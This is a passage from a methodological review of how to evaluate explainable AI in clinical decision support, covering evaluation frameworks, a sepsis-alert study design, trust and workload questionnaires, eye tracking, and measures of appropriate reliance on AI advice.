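Jin, Li and colleagues published the Clinical XAI Guidelines for medical imaging in 2023. Babakov and colleagues list five principles for designing and evaluating clinical explanations: understandability, clinical relevance, truthfulness, informative plausibility and computational efficiency. Truthfulness corresponds to faithfulness. Computational efficiency matters because a radiologist won't wait long for a heat map.

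Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, arrange their outcomes in a sequence. A clinician must be able to read the explanation before it can affect understanding, satisfaction or trust, and these affect whether the clinician would use the tool. The framework also covers two possible harms of too much trust, automation bias and confirmation bias (favouring evidence that supports existing beliefs). To detect them, researchers compare the clinician's decision with both the tool's recommendation and the correct action, and record how long the decision took.

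Wysocki and colleagues studied 23 healthcare professionals using CORONET, a tool that helps decide whether to admit cancer patients who have COVID-19. Participants judged five invented patients with only the tool's score, then five others with the score and an explanation. In each set, the tool wrongly recommended sending one patient home. Over-reliance with and without the explanation can therefore be compared using only one patient from each set, and any difference might be due to the patients rather than the explanation.

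The Dagstuhl participants worked out a study design for a similar decision. A nurse has to choose which of 10 patients gets the one free intensive care bed. She chooses once on her own and again after seeing the AI's ranking. One group of nurses sees only the ranking, a second sees the ranking with counterfactuals, and a third sees it with feature attributions that compare one patient with another. The AI is right in 80% of the tasks, and the researchers report results separately for right and wrong advice. This design would isolate what the explanation adds, though a nurse who did 20 tasks would see only four wrong recommendations.

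| Framework | Basis | What researchers assess | Human factors | Evidence that using it leads to better systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues | Review of 82 user studies | Separately defined properties, chosen to suit the situation | Experience, attitude to AI, difficulty of the case, mental effort | None reported; they call for validation |
| Gambetti and colleagues | Survey of 17 studies | Technical validity, trust, usability, ethical and legal issues | Workload, fit with clinical work, needs of different groups | None reported |
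| CLIX-M, by Brankovic and colleagues | Developed with input from clinicians | 14 items on clinical, machine and decision attributes | Clinical and decision attributes | Its developers call it a first step |
| Clinical XAI Guidelines, by Jin and colleagues | Work on medical image analysis | Five criteria, including truthfulness | Understandability, but no separate criterion for workload or reliance | Babakov and colleagues mention none |
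| Wysocki and colleagues | Earlier research, then a trial run with 23 professionals | Ease of reading, understanding, trust, satisfaction, bias, willingness to use | Background, knowledge, expectations | Tried on one tool, with no comparison against working without the framework |
| Stumpf and colleagues | Discussion among 20 researchers | Fidelity, stability, understanding, trust, reliance, team performance | Task load, experience with AI | None reported; the designs are proposals |

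The standard in the last column is hard to meet. Applying a framework to one tool shows only that researchers can use the framework. To show that it leads to better systems, some teams would have to develop tools with it and others without it, and researchers would then have to compare the decisions clinicians made with each set of tools.

Without such evidence, the choice depends on the study's purpose. The Dagstuhl design is the best starting point for testing whether an explanation improves decisions, because it measures decisions directly and measures trust separately from reliance. The list by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues is more useful for choosing secondary outcomes, and CLIX-M for reporting. The Dagstuhl advice on audits is less convincing. For someone auditing a system, Stumpf and colleagues drop performance and reliance but keep self-reported trust among the most important measures,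 even though a good audit of a bad system should lower the auditor's trust in it.

### Agreement with clinicians' own reasoning

The frameworks can lead to different judgements of an explanation that matches what a clinician would have said. In *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations*, clinicians compared standard protocols with the decision paths of a model that predicts blood glucose in people with diabetes. The researchers counted the match with medical knowledge as meeting CLIX-M's requirement for clinical plausibility. Wysocki and colleagues, however, treat confirmation bias as one of the dangers to check for, and an explanation that repeats a doctor's own reasoning could easily encourage it.

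Clinicians want explanations that make medical sense. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a study with 112 clinicians and developers in which the clinicians wanted explanations to be clinically plausible and relied on established knowledge, while the developers cared most about interpreting the model and discovering new patterns. The clinicians' preference is reasonable, because an odd explanation can reveal a fault, as in the chest drain example.

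But a match with medical knowledge is poor evidence that an explanation describes the model correctly. Gambetti and colleagues describe a study of sepsis prediction in which 10 physicians guessed the three inputs that had mattered most to the model. The researchers then showed them the output of LIME, another feature attribution method. The study reported agreement on at least two of the three inputs in 69% of cases, and 78% of physicians were satisfied with the explanations. Yet the LIME explanations were inconsistent. The physicians and LIME could both have named familiar signs of sepsis and both been wrong about the model.

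Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues distinguish whether an explanation describes the model correctly, whether it is medically correct, and whether the user expected it. Of their 82 studies, 25 examined whether users expected the explanation and 11 whether it was medically correct, but only one examined whether it described the model correctly. Some of the studies linked expected explanations to greater trust and confidence. An explanation that misrepresents the model could therefore make doctors more confident just because it matches what they expected. In *Clinical XAI*, Mesinovic and Zhu reviewed 97 studies and rightly counted agreement with medical knowledge separately from effects on decisions.

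The term "informative plausibility" in the Clinical XAI Guidelines suggests a way to settle the matter. Plausibility is informative if explanations look sensible when the advice is right and odd when it is wrong, which researchers can test. Suppose a sepsis alert goes off for 100 patients, 40 of whom have sepsis, and doctors judge whether the reasons shown with each alert make sense. With one explanation method, doctors find the reasons sensible for 36 of the 40 correct alerts and 54 of the 60 false ones. An alert with sensible reasons is then correct 40% of the time (36 of 90), the same as alerts overall, so the reasons don't help doctors tell correct alerts from false ones.

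With another method, the reasons make sense in 32 of the correct alerts and 18 of the false ones. An alert with sensible reasons is correct 64% of the time (32 of 50), and an alert with odd reasons 16% of the time (8 of 50). This method is far more useful, but it would score lower in a study that only asked doctors how plausible the explanations were, because its reasons make sense in 50 alerts, compared with 90 for the first method. Something similar may have happened with a sleep-staging tool in the survey by Gambetti and colleagues. The tool's explanations helped convince technicians that its predictions were right but did not show which predictions were ambiguous.

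### Outcomes for a sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Doctors try to treat it early with antibiotics and fluids, but early signs such as fever and a fast heartbeat have many other causes. Suppose an emergency department has software that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from vital signs and blood tests and alerts the doctor when the risk is high. The developers want to add a chart of feature attributions, which would show how much findings such as high lactate or a fast heartbeat raised a patient's calculated risk.

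They claim that the chart helps doctors decide whom to treat, so they should compare it with the same alert without a chart. Before recruiting any doctors, they should check that the attributions are faithful and that similar patients get similar charts. Stumpf and colleagues recommend this order, which avoids wasting doctors' time on a chart that misdescribes the model.

The primary outcome should be how well doctors decide whether to start treatment for sepsis, because that is the decision the chart is supposed to improve. A panel of experts can establish afterwards who had sepsis, using the full medical record but not the alert. Deaths matter more to patients, but most patients would get the same treatment with or without the chart, so any effect on deaths would probably be too small to detect without a very large trial.

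Since missed sepsis usually does more harm than unnecessary antibiotics, the researchers should use a weighted score instead of counting correct decisions. Suppose emergency doctors agree beforehand that they would accept up to 10 unnecessary treatments to treat one more patient with sepsis. The score is then the number of patients with sepsis who are treated, minus a tenth of the number without sepsis who are treated. The table shows invented results for 100 patients with suspected infection, 20 of whom have sepsis.

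| Display | Treated, with sepsis (of 20) | Treated, without sepsis (of 80) | Correct decisions | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert only | 15 | 20 | 75 | 13.0 |
| Alert with bar chart | 17 | 28 | 69 | 14.2 |
| Alert with coloured chart | 16 | 35 | 61 | 12.5 |
| Alert with short chart | 14 | 5 | 89 | 13.5 |

The bar chart reduces the number of correct decisions but improves the score, because treating two more patients with sepsis outweighs giving eight unnecessary treatments. The coloured chart also helps doctors find one more case, but this benefit doesn't outweigh the 15 unnecessary treatments.

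**Untreated sepsis as a harm outcome.** Doctors using the short chart leave one more patient with sepsis untreated than doctors using the alert alone, but the chart still scores better because they also avoid 15 unnecessary treatments. Researchers should therefore count untreated patients with sepsis separately and decide in advance how large an increase would rule out a chart, however good its score. Unnecessary antibiotics also do harm, but they already lower the score, and doctors can stop them once they learn that the patient doesn't have sepsis.

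The count should include patients who trigger no alert, since doctors who come to depend on the software may be reassured when no alert appears. The two patients whom CORONET wrongly recommended sending home illustrate this risk. Both needed admission for problems related to chemotherapy, which the tool did not assess because it was built to judge the severity of COVID-19. A study of the sepsis alert should include patients whose sepsis the model is likely to miss.

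**Reliance.** Reliance is a secondary outcome because it helps explain a change in the score. Researchers can record the doctor's plan before and after the alert, as in the nephrology trial, and again separate right advice from wrong. They should include partial changes, such as giving antibiotics but holding back fluids, which a simple record of whether the doctor followed the advice would leave out. In another sepsis study that Gambetti and colleagues describe, 24 intensive care clinicians used a tool that recommended treatments. Some ignored its advice, some relied on it, and others combined part of it with their own judgement.

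**Time and mental effort.** An explanatory chart that takes a minute to read could delay treatment or keep the doctor from another patient, so researchers should time the decision from the moment the alert appears. They should measure mental effort separately, because a doctor can decide just as quickly while working harder, and may then have less attention left for the next patient. A short questionnaire after a block of cases would be less disruptive than questions after every alert. Explanations can also be too detailed. In a study of a tool for predicting blood-clotting problems, clinicians found the most detailed of three explanations too complex.

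**Trust.** Researchers should measure trust because doctors who distrust a useful alert may stop reading it. But trust should not be the primary outcome, because more trust is good only if the model is trustworthy. If the sepsis model is weak, a helpful chart might reduce doctors' trust by showing how often the alert depends on a fast heartbeat alone. A favourable answer about trust also doesn't show that an explanation is sound. In the LIME study, 68% of the physicians viewed explainability positively as a reason for trust, even though the explanations they had seen were inconsistent.

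## Measuring trust, understanding and mental effort

Researchers can't see how much a doctor trusts a system, so they usually ask her, often using questions they wrote themselves. The questions that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues collected from healthcare studies include "Do you trust the AI assistance?" and "I trust the system as it provides interpretations of the results". The second includes a reason for the trust, so a doctor who trusts the system because it was right all last week has no good way to answer it.

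Published questionnaires measure each attitude with several statements, and the wording stays the same from study to study. Robert Hoffman and colleagues wrote two for explainable AI, one about trust and one about satisfaction with explanations. "Trust in Automation" is a common name for two different questionnaires, one by Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues (2000) and one by Moritz Körber (2019). Andreas Holzinger and colleagues designed the System Causability Scale with medical explanations in mind. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures how much effort a task takes.

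| Questionnaire | What it measures | Format | A typical item, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman's trust scale | Trust in an AI tool | 8 statements, rated 1 to 5 | The tool's outputs are predictable |
| Jian's Trust in Automation | Trust and distrust of a machine | 12 statements, rated 1 to 7 | I am suspicious of the system |
| Körber's Trust in Automation | Trust and its likely causes | 19 statements, rated 1 to 5 | I can rely on the system |
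| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | Satisfaction with an explanation | 8 statements, rated 1 to 5 | The explanation has enough detail |
| System Causability Scale | Whether explanations convey causes | 10 statements, rated 1 to 5 | I needed no help to understand the explanations |
| NASA-TLX | Effort | 6 ratings from 0 to 100 | How mentally demanding was the task? |

### Trust questionnaires

Most trust scales mix positive and negative statements. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a paper on AI for fact-checking, uses ten statements based on a scale by McKnight and colleagues. Users rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Two are negative, such as "The AI system is NOT truthful in providing information to me", so researchers reverse their ratings, and a 2 counts as a 4. Someone who ticked 5 for everything without reading would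 still average 4.2, but the researchers would see that the answers contradict each other and know not to use them.

The paper misleadingly labels this scale "subjective reliance". Agreeing with "I would feel comfortable acting on the information given to me" shows what a user expects to do, which may differ from what they do when a patient is waiting.

There is some evidence that these scales measure trust. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, had 1,485 people watch trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems (self-driving cars and chatbots) and rate them. The results supported Hoffman's scale, while Jian's needed some changes. Trust and distrust behaved like two separate attitudes, so a single score can hide the fact that a user feels both. But none of the systems gave medical advice, and researchers often reword the statements for clinicians.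 For example, *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study in nephrology and obstetrics, used a trust in automation scale with a statement about harm to "my clinical decision-making". The change is sensible, but evidence for the original wording may not apply to the new wording.

### What raises a trust rating

A valid scale can still give a high score for reasons that have little to do with the system's quality. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), clinicians rated their trust in the AI's decision for each image. Their ratings averaged 7.55 when they agreed with the diagnosis and 4.8 when they disagreed. Explanations raised trust by about 17.5% compared with an earlier phase in which clinicians saw only the AI's diagnosis. Their trust did not change when the system reported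 low confidence, although that was the information most relevant to whether they should trust it.

Whether an explanation agrees with clinicians' own views also affects how they judge it. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) reports that lay people tended to trust explanations faithful to the model, while medical experts trusted those that matched their own expectations. A senior neonatal doctor interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth".

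Trust can also rise just because people have used the system. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) compared four versions of a breast cancer tool that explained its output to different degrees. Trust did not differ significantly between the first version and any of the other three. After using the tool, however, clinicians trusted it more than they had trusted AI beforehand, whichever version they had seen. If researchers had tested only the most detailed version, they would probably have attributed the increase to its explanations.

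Some studies ask clinicians to rate written descriptions of AI systems rather than systems they have used. In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, 68 clinicians each judged the AI in one of three written scenarios. They rated explainability lower for a triage system (3.92) than for the other two (4.47 and 4.54), but their ratings of trustworthiness did not differ significantly. With so few clinicians in each group, the study could detect only large differences. The scenarios also described different clinical tasks, so even a clear difference in trust might have come from the task rather than from explainability. Clinicians who only read that a system explains its advice also haven't had to interpret an explanation or seen the system make a mistake.

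Researchers can also ask clinicians what they think their trust depends on. In a questionnaire by Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, 41 health professionals ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability, but still wanted explanations in every clinical context to support their own reasoning. In their presentation *Towards HCXAI*, the researchers caution that their sample came mostly from Navarra, Spain, and that recruiting by email may have attracted people already interested in AI. The answers are useful for deciding what to build, but they are weaker evidence of how trust would change if a hospital added explanations, because people are often wrong about what influences them.

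### Satisfaction and understanding

On the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, users rate whether an explanation seems complete, is useful, and helps them judge when to trust the system. The last rating reflects users' beliefs about their own ability, not whether they rely on the system appropriately. A doctor who wrongly believes she can spot the system's mistakes could still give a high rating.

Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, adapted two statements from the scale, about whether the explanation was easy to understand and whether it helped with the decision. Ten Italian clinicians each reviewed 10 real COVID-19 patients, with a prediction of whether the patient needed a hospital bed and three kinds of explanation. They liked SHAP best because it was simple. The researchers had chosen the cases so that half of the predictions were wrong, yet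 the clinicians agreed with 86% of them on average. Across the 100 reviews, they therefore accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong predictions, even if they accepted all 50 correct ones. The satisfaction ratings would not have revealed this problem, although some of those predictions may have been defensible, since "wrong" here means different from what the hospital did during the pandemic.

Two clinicians rated each case independently, and no pair reached even moderate agreement about any of the three methods. Because the ratings varied so much and there were only 10 participants, a different group might have preferred a different method.

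Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, also found that feature attribution did best, in a study of 39 nurses and physicians. Besides collecting ratings, they asked participants to list the five findings that best showed a patient was at high risk, and let them change the list after each explanation. This is better than asking whether an explanation was influential, because it records an actual change. However, the attribution charts showed five to seven findings, while the counterfactuals and rules averaged fewer than four, so the charts had an advantage in a task that asked for five. The changes also did not necessarily improve the lists.

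Nearly half of the participants in that study wanted several kinds of explanation together. In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), 14 health professionals in Bangladesh likewise preferred a hybrid explanation in 71% of their responses, though all had less than five years' clinical experience. These preferences can help a developer choose a first design, but combined explanations take longer to read.

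The System Causability Scale measures causability, which *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) describes as the extent to which explanations help people form a causal understanding from a model's correlations. Researchers add the ten ratings and divide by 50, which gives a score between 0.2 and 1. All ten statements are positive, so someone who strongly agrees with everything gets a perfect score. A more serious problem is the interpretability gap. A doctor who sees that high creatinine raised a patient's predicted risk may supply the cause from her own knowledge of kidney failure and credit the explanation for it.

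Researchers can test understanding directly by having doctors predict the model's output for new patients, as volunteers do in some human-grounded evaluations. They can also change one input, such as lactate, and ask doctors which way the risk score would move. Researchers should hide the explanation during the test, because a heat map centred on the heart might reveal the finding.

The total score on such a test can be misleading. Suppose a radiologist's own reading matches the model's output on 30 of 40 new X-rays. If she assumes that the output will always match her reading, she will predict 30 outputs correctly without understanding the model. After studying heat maps for an hour, she correctly predicts 28 of those 30 outputs and 6 of the other 10. Her total has risen only from 30 to 34, but she can now predict more than half of the outputs that differ from her reading. Researchers should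 therefore report a separate score for cases where the model's output differs from the clinician's reading.

A doctor who can predict a model's output may still not know whether it is right, so even a good result on this test doesn't guarantee better decisions. In 2020, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared prediction tests with real decision tasks, outside medicine, and found that how people did on the tests did not predict how they did on the decisions.

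### Ratings compared with prescriptions

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, checked doctors' ratings against their behaviour. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) for written cases of sepsis. Each doctor worked through 16 cases, seeing either no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, a dose recommended by AI, or the AI's dose with a simple list of the factors behind it.

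The AI's advice shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml per hour compared with no advice. With an explanation added, the shift was 85 ml per hour, so the explanation gave the advice no extra influence. Afterwards, the doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 on average, on a scale of 1 to 5. These ratings did not correlate with how closely a doctor's prescriptions followed the explained advice.

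Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports are of doubtful value for assessing explanations, but their results support a narrower claim, that ratings of usefulness can't replace a measure of influence. A doctor might call an explanation useful because it helped her reject a bad dose. Her rating would then be accurate even though she moved away from the advice. The researchers couldn't check this because nobody knows the correct dose for these patients. They also tested only one basic kind of explanation, and some of the doctors thought the listed factors made no physiological sense.

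Reported trust is related to behaviour. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study of 223 dermatologists in which self-reported trust accounted for up to 24% of the variation in reliance. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, which is respectable for a questionnaire but leaves at least three quarters of the variation unexplained. The dermatologists with the most and the least trust also tended to rely on the system too much or too little.

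Researchers sometimes infer reliance from ratings alone. In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026), health professionals who reported more trust in AI summaries also reported more confidence in the exercise plans they made (a correlation of 0.46). The paper takes this as a sign that reliance increased with trust. But both measures are self-ratings, so the correlation could arise because some people tend to give higher ratings than others, even if they didn't rely on the summaries.

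### Effort and decision time

To complete NASA-TLX, a doctor rates a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, the effort it took, her frustration, and how well she thinks she did. Higher numbers mean a heavier load, so the performance scale runs from success to failure. In the full version, she also compares the six factors in 15 pairs and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to her workload. The number of times she picks a factor becomes its weight.

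Suppose she has used an explained sepsis alert and gives these ratings.

| Factor | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Time pressure | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Own performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Frustration | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted score is 870 ÷ 15 = 58, while the plain average of the six ratings is 45. Many researchers use the plain average to save time, but the low rating for physical demand, which hardly matters for reading a screen, lowers that average. Either version is acceptable if a study uses it throughout and reports which one it used.

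A low mental effort score may mean that the explanation was easy to follow or that the doctor didn't read it. Decision time is also ambiguous. In the prescribing experiment, doctors took 79 seconds per case with AI advice and 83 with the explanation added, and the times did not differ significantly between conditions. This suggests that the explanation didn't slow doctors much, but the times could also be similar because most doctors only glanced at it. A longer time would be just as hard to interpret, since it could reflect confusion or careful checking.

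Bergomi and colleagues used time as a proxy for mental load and measured it from recordings of two clinicians who thought aloud as they worked. Talking itself takes time and effort, so these times can't be compared with those of doctors working in silence.

### Thinking aloud, interviews and eye tracking

In a think-aloud session, clinicians say what they are thinking while they do a task. Kelly and colleagues combined think-aloud sessions with interviews at a Danish online mental health clinic, where psychologists tried out a model that estimates which of four treatments suits a patient. The psychologists worked out what the display meant, then considered what could go wrong before deciding whether to rely on the model. They were willing to use it for screening before the clinical interview if it had safeguards such as flagging suicide risk. A trust score of 4 out of 5 would not have shown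 those conditions, which the clinic needs to know before it introduces the model.

A leading question can easily spoil an interview. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a moderator asked one participant whether the explanations had helped improve trust in the AI, and the participant answered "Yes". It would have been better to ask what, if anything, had changed the participant's mind. Another participant said they trusted the system completely, but also that they hadn't understood its advice at first. Interviews can reveal this kind of discrepancy, which a questionnaire about trust alone would miss.

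Eye tracking avoids leading questions and doesn't require participants to talk. A follow-up to the prescribing experiment, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), put 19 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient. Wearing glasses that recorded where they looked, the doctors chose doses for six patients, saw the AI's recommendation beside four explanations, and could then change their doses. In two of the six cases, the recommended dose was dangerously high or low.

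The doctors looked at the AI's screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra attention went to the recommendation. Each explanation received about 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but too few doctors took part to tell whether that difference was real. Each patient's explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so the study couldn't show whether an explanation that exposed a flaw would have attracted more attention.

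The doctors' ratings of how useful an explanation was did not correlate with how much they looked at it. They gave the lowest rating, 1.4 out of 4, to the explanation that described influential patients from the training data, yet relative to its size on the screen, they looked at it more than at any of the other three. This is probably because it contained a lot of text, and reading takes longer than looking at a chart. Neither gaze nor ratings can therefore be used as a substitute for measuring usefulness.

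Gaze is better suited to the narrower question of whether people go back to the image after the AI gives its output. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* presents it as a way to study this in chest X-ray reading, and as a supplement to behavioural outcomes. If a radiologist accepts a false finding, it helps to know whether she checked the image and misread it or never checked, because the remedies differ.

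### When lower trust is better

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies and reported that explanations raised clinicians' trust in five, could raise or lower it in two, and had no clear effect in three. This count has limited value because the studies measured very different things. One of the five did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust. Another was a survey that linked two opinions, finding that 295 physicians in Taiwan were more inclined to trust AI they considered explainable. Among the three with no clear effect, one had two participants and another used radiologists' confidence as a sign of trust.

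The two studies with mixed results, both by Mohammad Naiseh and colleagues, are more useful because they examined how clinicians misjudge when to trust the AI. Some physicians and pharmacists skipped explanations that they found long or redundant, and others used them only to confirm what they already thought. Explanations made participants more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations but did not help them identify the incorrect ones. None of the ten studies assessed how much trust the system deserved, so a rise in trust can't count as a success in any of them.

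Tongze Zhang and colleagues tested a decision support system that adapted its explanations to the user's emotions, and users found it clearer and more trustworthy than a basic version. In a 2026 exchange of letters, Vera Sorin and Eyal Klang objected that an empathic manner could help users accept accurate advice but also make them less likely to reject inaccurate advice. Bae, Zhang and colleagues accepted this distinction in *Authors' Reply* (2026). Their study had not measured decision accuracy, error detection or reliance, and had not varied whether the advice was correct.

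Both versions used the same model to predict cannabis intoxication, so the empathic one was no more accurate, although users trusted it more. The extra trust may still have been justified, because users of the basic version may have trusted a good model too little. Bae and colleagues suggest testing this by varying the correctness of the advice and the communication style separately.

A fall in trust is a good result when it brings trust in a system, or in a single piece of its advice, closer to what is warranted. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), participants tended to become more confident in the model's wrong predictions as the model gave more explanation. An explanation that lowered their confidence in those predictions would have been better, even if it had also lowered the study's average trust score.

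Clinicians' trust in the system as a whole can become more accurate as it falls. To measure this, researchers can use a question from *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which asked participants to estimate the AI's accuracy as a percentage, and compare the answers with the real figure. Suppose a model is right in 72% of cases, and doctors guess 90% at first and 75% after a week with explanations. Their trust has fallen by 15 points, but their error has shrunk from 18 points to 3. If their estimate had fallen to 50% instead, they would have underestimated the model by 22 points, a slightly larger error than the one they started with. Researchers should calculate the error for each doctor before averaging, because a group in which half guess 95% and half guess 55% also averages 75%, even though its members are off by an average of 20 points.

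### Choosing instruments

Studies should use a measure only if a bad explanation would score poorly on it. Satisfaction ratings often don't meet this standard, because a misleading explanation can be clear and pleasant to read. Asking doctors to predict the model's output does meet it, because they can't learn how a model behaves from an explanation that misdescribes it. A trust scale meets it only if the study includes wrong advice or a worse model, so that doctors have a reason to trust the model less.

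For the sepsis alert, this would mean recording the treatment decision in every case and ending with a prediction test on a few new patients. Doctors could then complete Hoffman's trust scale, with its wording unchanged, and estimate how often the alert was right. NASA-TLX is worth adding if the chart takes more than a few seconds to read. Think-aloud sessions slow decisions down, so they belong in a pilot study, where they can also reveal a confusing chart before the main study starts. Eye tracking is worthwhile only if the researchers need to know whether doctors looked at the chart at all.

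## Measuring reliance and whether it was warranted

Researchers can measure reliance directly from clinicians' decisions, which is better than inferring it from a questionnaire. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the "subjective reliance" scale accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI. But researchers can count reliance in many ways, and different methods can give very different impressions of the same doctor.

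The earlier example of 100 cases shows how they differ. Suppose each case is a chest X-ray and the doctor says whether there is a pneumothorax. With only two possible answers, she and the model agree whenever both are right (74 cases) or both are wrong (4 cases). They disagree in the other 22. After seeing the advice, she switches in 8 of those, 5 times from wrong to right and 3 times from right to wrong.

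### Agreement and switching

The simplest measure is the agreement rate:

agreement rate = final answers that match the advice ÷ all final answers

The doctor's agreement rate is 86%, from the 78 cases where she agreed at the start and the 8 where she switched. Researchers can calculate it from ordinary hospital records, because it doesn't require her answer from before she saw the advice. But her agreement rate would still have been 78% if she had never looked at the advice.

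With numerical estimates, researchers also have to decide how close counts as agreement. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate gestational age (how far a pregnancy has progressed) from ultrasound images of the fetal head. The model gave its estimate as a range of about two weeks, and clinicians counted as agreeing with it if their estimate fell inside that range. They agreed 35% of the time before they had seen any of the model's estimates.

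Switching removes this kind of coincidence. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of how an inflated view of one's own competence affects reliance on AI, reports it alongside agreement:

switching rate = answers changed to match the advice ÷ cases where the first answer differed from the advice

The doctor's switching rate is 8 out of 22, or 36%. This shows that the advice influences her, but not whether it improves her decisions. Another doctor with the same rate could have switched from wrong to right all 8 times.

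### Weight of advice

A doctor choosing a dose can move part of the way towards the advice. Weight of advice measures how far she goes:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − advice)

If a sonographer first estimates 210 days, sees a model's estimate of 200 and settles on 206, she has moved 4 of the 10 days between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.4. A value of 0 means she didn't move, and 1 means she adopted the model's estimate. A negative value means she moved away from the advice, and a value above 1 means she went past it. The weight of advice measures reliance, though many researchers call it a measure of trust.

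Weight of advice becomes unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice. If a clinician's first estimate is 200 days, the model's estimate is 201 and the clinician settles on 205, the value is 5. One such case among 20 would raise the average to about 0.73 if the other 19 were all 0.50. Nicolson and colleagues therefore left out cases where the clinician's first estimate was within a week of the model's.

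An average weight of advice of 0.5 could mean either that everyone moved halfway toward the advice or that half of them adopted it and the other half ignored it, so researchers should show the whole distribution. Like the switching rate, weight of advice also rises when people follow the advice more, whether the advice is good or bad.

### Separating right advice from wrong

Researchers can account for the quality of the advice by calculating the agreement rate separately for cases where the advice was right and cases where it was wrong. The doctor's final answers match 79 of the model's 90 right answers (88%) and 7 of its 10 wrong ones (70%).

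*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of AI advice based on several kinds of data, shows why reliance on right and wrong advice needs to be measured separately. Explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each kind of data. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect of explanations on how often participants followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so there was no sign that explanations made participants more selective.

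The split still doesn't separate answers influenced by the advice from those that matched it by coincidence. In 4 of the 7 cases where the doctor's final answer matched wrong advice, she had given the same wrong answer before seeing the advice. In those cases the model failed to correct her but didn't mislead her. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that this difference matters ethically, because misleading a competent person is worse than failing to help someone who would have been wrong anyway.

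### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask for a first answer and leave out the cases where it matches the advice. They calculate two ratios from the rest:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected by following right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

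Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and 1 is best. In 16 cases, the doctor was wrong and the model was right. She accepted the correction in 5 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 5/16, or 31%. In 6 cases, she was right and the model was wrong. She kept her answer in 3 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 3/6, or 50%.

The earlier example also included two heat maps, each of which brought her score to 86. She accepted nearly all the advice with one because it impressed her, while the other helped her spot bad advice. The table compares the two heat maps on each measure.

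| Measure | Advice only | Impressive map | Revealing map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers, of 100 | 82 | 86 | 86 |
| Agreement rate | 86% | 96% | 84% |
| Switching rate | 36% | 82% | 27% |
| Agreement with right advice | 88% | 96% | 89% |
| Agreement with wrong advice | 70% | 100% | 40% |
| Relative AI reliance | 31% | 75% | 38% |
| Relative self-reliance | 50% | 0% | 100% |

Agreement with right advice differs little between the displays, because she was right from the start in 74 of the 90 cases. The two ratios differ clearly between the maps. The impressive map more than doubles her relative AI reliance and reduces her relative self-reliance to zero. The revealing map raises her relative self-reliance to its maximum but barely helps her accept corrections.

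Researchers need both ratios because an explanation can raise one and lower the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found this with explanations that included examples. These explanations led to higher relative AI reliance than feature-based explanations did, but relative self-reliance was somewhere between 1% and 25% lower than with no explanation.

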